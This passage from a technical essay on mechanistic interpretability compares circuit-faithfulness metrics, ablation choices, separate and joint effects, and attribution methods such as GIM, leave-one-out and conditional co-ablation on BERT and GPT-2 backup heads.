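Neither Tan and colleagues nor Edin and colleagues tested GIM on InterpBench. Such a test could show whether GIM ranks true edges higher or is just better at building circuits that perform well. A good result wouldn't settle how GIM does on larger models, though. The InterpBench model for IOI has only six layers with four heads each. Its training also ties each step of the task to particular components, which probably leaves little of the redundancy that GIM is designed to handle. And if few components reduce performance on the task, GIM's apparent ability to get the signs of effects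 right would make little difference.

### How ablation choices change circuit scores

Any circuit score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) breaks the method down into six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs; separate queries, keys and values; neurons; sparse features |
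| Component | Nodes, edges or longer branches |
| Replacement value | Counterfactual activation, zero, mean or noise |
| Token positions | All positions or particular ones |
| Direction | Ablate the original run or restore original activations in another run |
| Set | Ablate the circuit or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all of these choices the same way, and that such differences can change the scores a lot. For example, a head might feed 50 later components, only three of which matter for the task. If we ablate nodes, keeping the head in the circuit preserves all 50 connections, whereas if we ablate edges, we can keep those three and replace the other 47. Ablating edges is the stricter test, though a diagram of the circuit might look the same in both cases. So if one study reports a score of 0.9 and another reports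 0.6, the difference may come from the tests rather than the circuits.

The replacement value also matters when we compute attributions. Arad and colleagues compared versions of EAP that scored edges using either counterfactual or mean activations, then tested every circuit with counterfactual activations. On IOI, the counterfactual version had a higher CPR with GPT-2 (1.20 compared with 0.29), but the mean version had a higher CPR with Qwen-2.5 (0.71 compared with 0.26). The mean version also did better on InterpBench, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.73, so the baseline that gives the best circuit performance is not necessarily the best for finding the true edges.

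One response is to standardize the test. *MIB* fixes the counterfactual for each prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit. This makes scores comparable across methods but doesn't show that a circuit would remain faithful under another kind of ablation.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit to work for a range of replacement values. They choose a region of inputs, and the circuit passes only if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full model's output when the components outside the circuit are set to any activations those inputs could produce. They check this with a verifier, a program that proves bounds on what a network can output, because testing samples can't establish it. Their search starts with the full model and removes a component whenever the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still passes.

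They compared these circuits with ones found by ordinary zero or mean ablation on four image datasets. Depending on the dataset, 38 to 58% of the zero-ablation circuits and 33 to 63% of the mean-ablation circuits passed the stricter test. The verified circuits all passed, as the method guarantees, and were about the same size as the others. So a circuit that looks faithful under one replacement value can fail under others, even if a more robust circuit of similar size exists.

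On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, finding a circuit with this guarantee took about 90 minutes on average, while the ordinary methods took a fraction of a second. The networks were small vision models. Current verifiers can't handle large language models, so a practical alternative for those is to score the same circuit with several replacement values and report all the results.

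## Deciding between separate and joint effects when tests disagree

The measured effect of a component also depends on how many other components we ablate with it. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with an analogy from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. The prisoner survives only if we stop both soldiers, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither was responsible.

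### Two effects that a score can estimate

The separate effect of a component is how much the target changes when we change that component alone. The joint effect is how much the target changes when we also change the components it interacts with. Two accurate methods can give the same component very different scores if one measures the separate effect and the other measures the joint effect.

Whether the separate or joint effect matters depends on what would cause the change. Suppose an officer commands both soldiers. If one rifle jams, the other shot still kills the prisoner, but if the officer withdraws the order, neither soldier fires. In the prompt that states twice that the kettle is blue, an early head that marks both copies of "blue" as the kettle's colour is like the officer, because ablating it could lower both attention scores. Changing the key at only one copy is like jamming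 one rifle, because it directly changes only that copy's score.

| Task | Effect to measure |
|---|---|
| Predict what deleting one sentence from a prompt will do | Separate |
| Check an estimate from attribution patching | Separate |
| Find out whether the model relied on a fact that the prompt repeats | Joint |
| List all the components that can carry out a behaviour | Joint |
| Disable a behaviour | Joint |
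| Remove many heads to make a model smaller | Effect of each head, given the heads already removed |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with using separate effects for the last two tasks. GPT-2 small has three main name mover heads for the Mary-and-John task and eight known backups. Ablating the three name movers lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 97%, but ablating the backups as well lowers it to 72%.

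An earlier version of the paper also tested removing half of the model's heads. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 112.6 when the researchers ranked the heads once and removed the lowest-ranked, and 80.6 when they measured the remaining heads again after each removal. Their explanation is that a head and its backup can both look unimportant at first, so a fixed ranking removes both.

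A joint effect belongs to a group, so it is harder to turn into a score for one part. Giving each of two soldiers half of the responsibility seems fair, but no experiment on one soldier would produce that half. The choice of group also matters, since stopping the first two soldiers could appear to have no effect if a third would still cause the same outcome.

### What TSG assumes

GIM's softmax rule, TSG, estimates a joint effect. Edin and colleagues assumed that any change would affect all the interacting attention scores. They call this assumption naive and acknowledge that a joint effect isn't always the right choice, because the assumption may not hold for some inputs, models and kinds of change.

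In the "blue" example, TSG's estimate was close when both copies lost attention, but three times too high when only one did.

It is hard to know in advance which case applies, because a change in an early layer can reach a later attention score by many paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Edin and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate whether a change would affect several interacting scores.

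For one pair of prompts, we can test whether a component changes redundant attention scores separately or together by patching it and comparing the later attention scores before and after. If only one of the redundant scores changes, the ordinary softmax gradient is probably the better choice for that head. This test takes an extra run for each component, so it is practical only for a few components whose scores are disputed.

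### Leave-one-out on BERT

Leave-one-out is the standard measure of separate effects for token attributions. It removes each token in turn, records the change in the output, and restores the token before removing the next. In their comparison of attribution methods on BERT, You and colleagues used leave-one-out as the reference.

They used two versions of BERT trained to classify sentiment, one on sentences from SST and the other on film reviews from IMDB. They hid one token at a time with the attention mask and measured the change in the logit of the predicted class. For each text, they calculated the correlation between these changes and a method's attributions, and averaged the correlations over the dataset.

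They also ran a cumulative removal test. Its score is the average output when they removed the least relevant tokens first, minus the average when they removed the most relevant first, so higher is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
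| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP, unlike AttnLRP, sends no credit through the softmax. Omitting this credit more than doubles the correlation with leave-one-out on SST but makes almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that the results differ because IMDB's longer texts contain more correlated words.

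You and colleagues also applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention to only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, using it in the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55 with leave-one-out, slightly better than using it in all twelve. Using it in the first six gave only 0.29. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from the softmax in the later layers. They attribute it to AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax, which can be poor when removing a token changes the attention scores a lot.

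### When leave-one-out gives a worse ranking

On IMDB, ranking tokens by leave-one-out gives a removal score of 3.14, less than half of AttnLRP's 6.36. This could not happen in an additive model if both tests removed single tokens in the same way. Removing a token would then lower the output by the same amount whichever other tokens were missing, so the leave-one-out ranking would be the best possible.

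Redundancy can produce this result. Suppose a model computes

f = 0.9(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.1x₃

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two words of praise and *x*₃ is a minor detail. All three inputs are 1, and removing one sets it to 0. Leave-one-out gives 0 to each word of praise and 0.1 to the detail, so it ranks the detail first.

| Ranking | Output, most relevant first | Output, least relevant first | Removal score |
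|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.0, 0.1, 0 | −0.23 |
| Praise first: x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.0, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.23 |

The leave-one-out scores are exact, but they give the worst ranking for removing several words. This could happen on IMDB because reviewers often state their verdict more than once in a long film review.

Some of the gap may instead come from a mismatch between the tests. To save time, You and colleagues removed the IMDB tokens in blocks of 16, but they computed leave-one-out for single tokens. On SST, where they removed single tokens in both tests, leave-one-out scored 0.78, only slightly lower than AttnLRP's 0.83. A gap this small is weak evidence of a real difference, because changing the rule in a single layer sometimes moved the removal score by more than 0.1.

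The two halves of the SST score also favor different methods. AttnLRP was better at finding tokens whose removal lowers the output quickly, but leave-one-out was better at finding tokens the model could do without. Redundancy should make leave-one-out do worse on both halves, which is the pattern on IMDB. The IMDB result is therefore consistent with redundancy but isn't a clean test of it.

### What the BERT results imply for GIM

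You et al. didn't test GIM. Like AttnLRP, GIM sends credit through the softmax, and TSG is designed to move that credit towards the joint effect, so I expect GIM's scores to match leave-one-out less well than CP-LRP's do. That would be a good reason not to use GIM to predict the effect of deleting one word, but it wouldn't show that GIM gets joint effects wrong.

The removal scores are harder to reconcile with the case for GIM, because CP-LRP has the best one on IMDB even though it ignores the softmax. If credit through the softmax were essential for finding groups of important tokens, CP-LRP should have done worse. Perhaps most of a word's effect on sentiment passes through the values, where attention self-repair doesn't make the gradient vanish.

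Passing some credit through the softmax may still help in early layers. On SST, using AttnLRP in the first two layers and CP-LRP in the other ten gave a removal score of 0.95, higher than using either method in every layer. The correlation with leave-one-out was 0.53, so this combination did well on both tests. Because the SST removal scores vary so much, the result would need confirmation on other data.

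A direct comparison of CP-LRP and GIM would be informative. Edin and colleagues list CP-LRP among the methods they compared, but it is missing from their main table of token results.

### Backups that wait

In attention self-repair, both copies of "blue" contribute on the original prompt, because the head attends to both. A backup head is more like a reserve, contributing only if the first head fails.

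Gong and colleagues measured this difference on the Mary-and-John task. In the intact model, the three name movers directly added 2.52 to the logit difference between the two names, and the eight backups added 0.57. With the name movers ablated, the backups added 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

They also compared joint ablations with the sums of separate ones:

| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate drops | Joint drop |
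|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating several heads together doesn't reveal the redundancy if the group leaves out the backup heads. Ablating the three name movers together lowers the logit difference by no more than the sum of their separate drops, so they look unimportant and independent. The redundancy appears only when we ablate the backups too. Even then, about half of the original logit difference remains, so other parts of the model also favour the right name.

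Ye's *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), which Gong and colleagues cite, found that joint ablation can do up to ten times the total damage from separate ablations.

### Conditional co-ablation

Finding backups by testing every group of heads is infeasible. Even testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes about 10,000 forward passes. Gong and colleagues instead start from a known set of important heads, *S*, and look for heads that become more important when *S* is missing. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), has four steps:

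1. Ablate each remaining head *u* in the intact model and measure the change in the logits.
2. Ablate all of *S* together and store the new logits.
3. With *S* still ablated, ablate each head *u* again and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities. A change that adds the same amount to every logit therefore has size zero. The method doesn't need a target score or a backward pass, and it takes about 290 forward passes per prompt on GPT-2 small.

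Subtracting the first measurement removes heads that were already important. For two heads, the change in *u*'s effect on the logits is exactly the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. If *S* contains several heads, the change is the sum of all interactions between *u* and members of *S*, including those involving three or more heads. CoAx captures this sum without measuring each interaction separately.

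The researchers gave CoAx the three name movers as *S* and checked where it ranked the eight backups among the other 141 heads. These are the AUROC scores:

| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Intact model | 0.600 |
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| EAP-IG | Intact model | 0.700 |
| GradDrop from AtP* | Intact model | 0.815 |
| Gradient attribution | After ablating *S* | 0.626 |
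| Single ablation | After ablating *S* | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Change between the two | 0.941 |

The comparison with the first four methods isn't quite fair, because CoAx is given the list of name mover heads and they aren't. The two methods that also ablate *S* are a fairer comparison, and CoAx beats both. Still, only four of its top eight heads are known backups, although some of the others may be backups that earlier researchers missed.

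Two controls make the result more convincing. The first was limited to heads in the last three layers, because all eight backups are there and a method could do well just by preferring late heads. CoAx still scored 0.909. The second replaced *S* with 16 other sets of three heads that lay at similar depths, did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount. The average AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the ablation disrupts the model.

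Normalization rescaling doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers held the LayerNorm scales at their original values, the AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth in importance, while the other heads' average growth became negative. Freezing the scale, as GIM does in its backward pass, made real backups easier to distinguish from other heads.

### Does the impossibility proof cover GIM?

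Gong and colleagues prove that a score from an intact model can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component if the score depends only on the component's activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the component alone.

The OR function is enough to show why. Let *p* be the main component and *b* its backup, and write the function as

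f = p + (1 − p)b

with both equal to 1. Let *n* be another component that is also equal to 1 but has no effect on *f*. The derivative is 0 for both *b* and *n*, and ablating either one alone changes nothing. Any score based on these three facts must therefore be the same for both. But if we set *p* to 0, *f* equals *b*, so ablating *b* now matters and ablating *n* still doesn't.

GIM doesn't strictly fit the definition because it replaces the ordinary derivative with a modified one. The modification doesn't help in this example because the gradient for *b* is 1 − *p* = 0, and halving it leaves 0. There is also no softmax for TSG to change, so GIM gives *b* and *n* the same score.

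Inside a softmax, GIM can use information that the proof leaves out. For a head with attention scores of (8, 8, 0) and contributions of (1, 1, 0), TSG raises the gradient for the first score from about 0.00008 to about 0.0045. If the third position also contributed 1, the gradient would be exactly 0 with or without TSG. Because TSG's gradient gives more weight to the contributions of the other positions, it makes it easier to distinguish a redundant group that matters from a head whose attention pattern makes no difference.

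The proof shows that GIM can't find every dormant backup, but not that it fails at the kind of redundancy it was designed for. The proof also describes perfectly dormant components, whereas real backups are only nearly dormant, which is why GradDrop does much better than chance.

Other information from the intact model can also help. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers ranked heads by how closely their output size correlated with that of the name movers. This gave an AUROC of 0.93 without ablating anything. It doesn't contradict the proof, because the score compares a head with other heads. However, some of the top-ranked heads had different roles. Ablating the top eight along with the name movers made the model prefer the wrong name, so correlated activity isn't enough to identify backups.

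### The reported comparison with GIM

In the same earlier version, a "fair GIM" scored only 0.63 when it had the same information as CoAx, which scored 0.91. This baseline doesn't appear to be GIM, so its score isn't strong evidence against GIM on backup heads. It is described only as computing gradient attributions after ablating the name movers, with no mention of a flatter softmax, frozen normalization or halving.

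The later version gives the same result, 0.626, but calls the method a conditional gradient, which is more accurate. The earlier version's simulations also include a "GIM-style" score, which measures how far a simulated effect points towards the answer and involves no attention softmax. Neither the 0.626 result nor this score should count as a measurement of GIM.

### Evidence beyond one task

Backup heads are known only for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, so the other tests of CoAx are less direct. In one, Gong and colleagues ablated *S* and then held another head at its original output so that it couldn't compensate. The resulting loss measures how much that head had been repairing. CoAx scores had a positive rank correlation with this loss in 11 of 12 settings, but the average correlation was only 0.12. CoAx therefore gives some information about repair in general, but much less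 than its result on the known backups might suggest.

They also tested eight other models on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They ablated the four main induction heads together with ten more heads that each method selected, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. CoAx did more damage than random selection on every model. Averaged over model families, CoAx did 6.7 times as much damage as random selection and GradDrop did 6.9 times as much, so CoAx had no clear advantage over GradDrop.

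An earlier version of the paper points out that many induction heads are active at the same time. Methods that examine only the intact model can therefore find them. The extra ablations seem most useful when a backup component is inactive until another component fails.

### Checking a disputed score

Suppose GIM gives a component a high score, but patching it alone has almost no effect. Neither result is enough to reject the other. The following procedure can usually show what is going on:

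1. Fix the target score, the baseline and the prompts, and use them for every measurement.
2. Ablate the disputed part *A* alone and record the drop in the target, *E*(*A*).
3. Choose a group *G* of parts that might compensate for *A*. Ablate *G* alone and record *E*(*G*).
4. Ablate *A* and *G* together and record *E*(*A*, *G*).
5. Calculate the interaction, *E*(*A*, *G*) − *E*(*A*) − *E*(*G*).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with random groups of the same size as *G*.

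For parts that support the target, a positive interaction means that they can substitute for each other, and a negative one means that they depend on each other. The interaction is 1 for the OR function and −1 for AND. It is 0.937 − 0.056 − 0.056 = 0.825 for the two copies of "blue", and 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 for the name movers and their backups as groups.

| Score of *A* | Effect of ablating *A* alone | Interaction | Likely explanation |
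|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near zero | The score is right for both questions |
| High | Low | Positive | The score reflects redundancy and doesn't predict a single ablation |
| Low | Low | Positive | The score misses redundancy |
| High | High | Negative | The parts depend on each other, so their separate effects overstate the joint effect |
| High | Low | Near zero | The score is too high, or *G* is missing a backup |

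Choosing *G* is the hardest step. For an attention score, the natural candidates are other positions that the head attends to strongly and that contribute about the same amount. For a token, they are other passages that contain the same information. For a head, CoAx can suggest candidates if we use the disputed head as *S*. On the Mary-and-John task, starting from one name mover gave an AUROC of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the full set of three name movers lowered the AUROC to 0.74, so it is better to start with a few heads we are fairly sure about.

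When *A* and *G* are redundant, we should compare the sum of their scores with their joint effect, because there is no single correct way to divide that effect between them. If the sum is close, GIM has estimated the joint effect well, even though each score is far from the effect of ablating that part alone. If the sum is several times larger than the joint effect, redundancy alone doesn't justify the high score.

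We can also check how the compensation works by ablating *A* again while holding the outputs of *G* at their original values. If the target falls much further, *G* was compensating for *A* by changing its output. When Gong and colleagues did this with CoAx's top eight heads, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. If holding *G* fixed makes no difference, we can next hold fixed the normalization scales and the attention weights in later layers, since either can compensate without a backup head.
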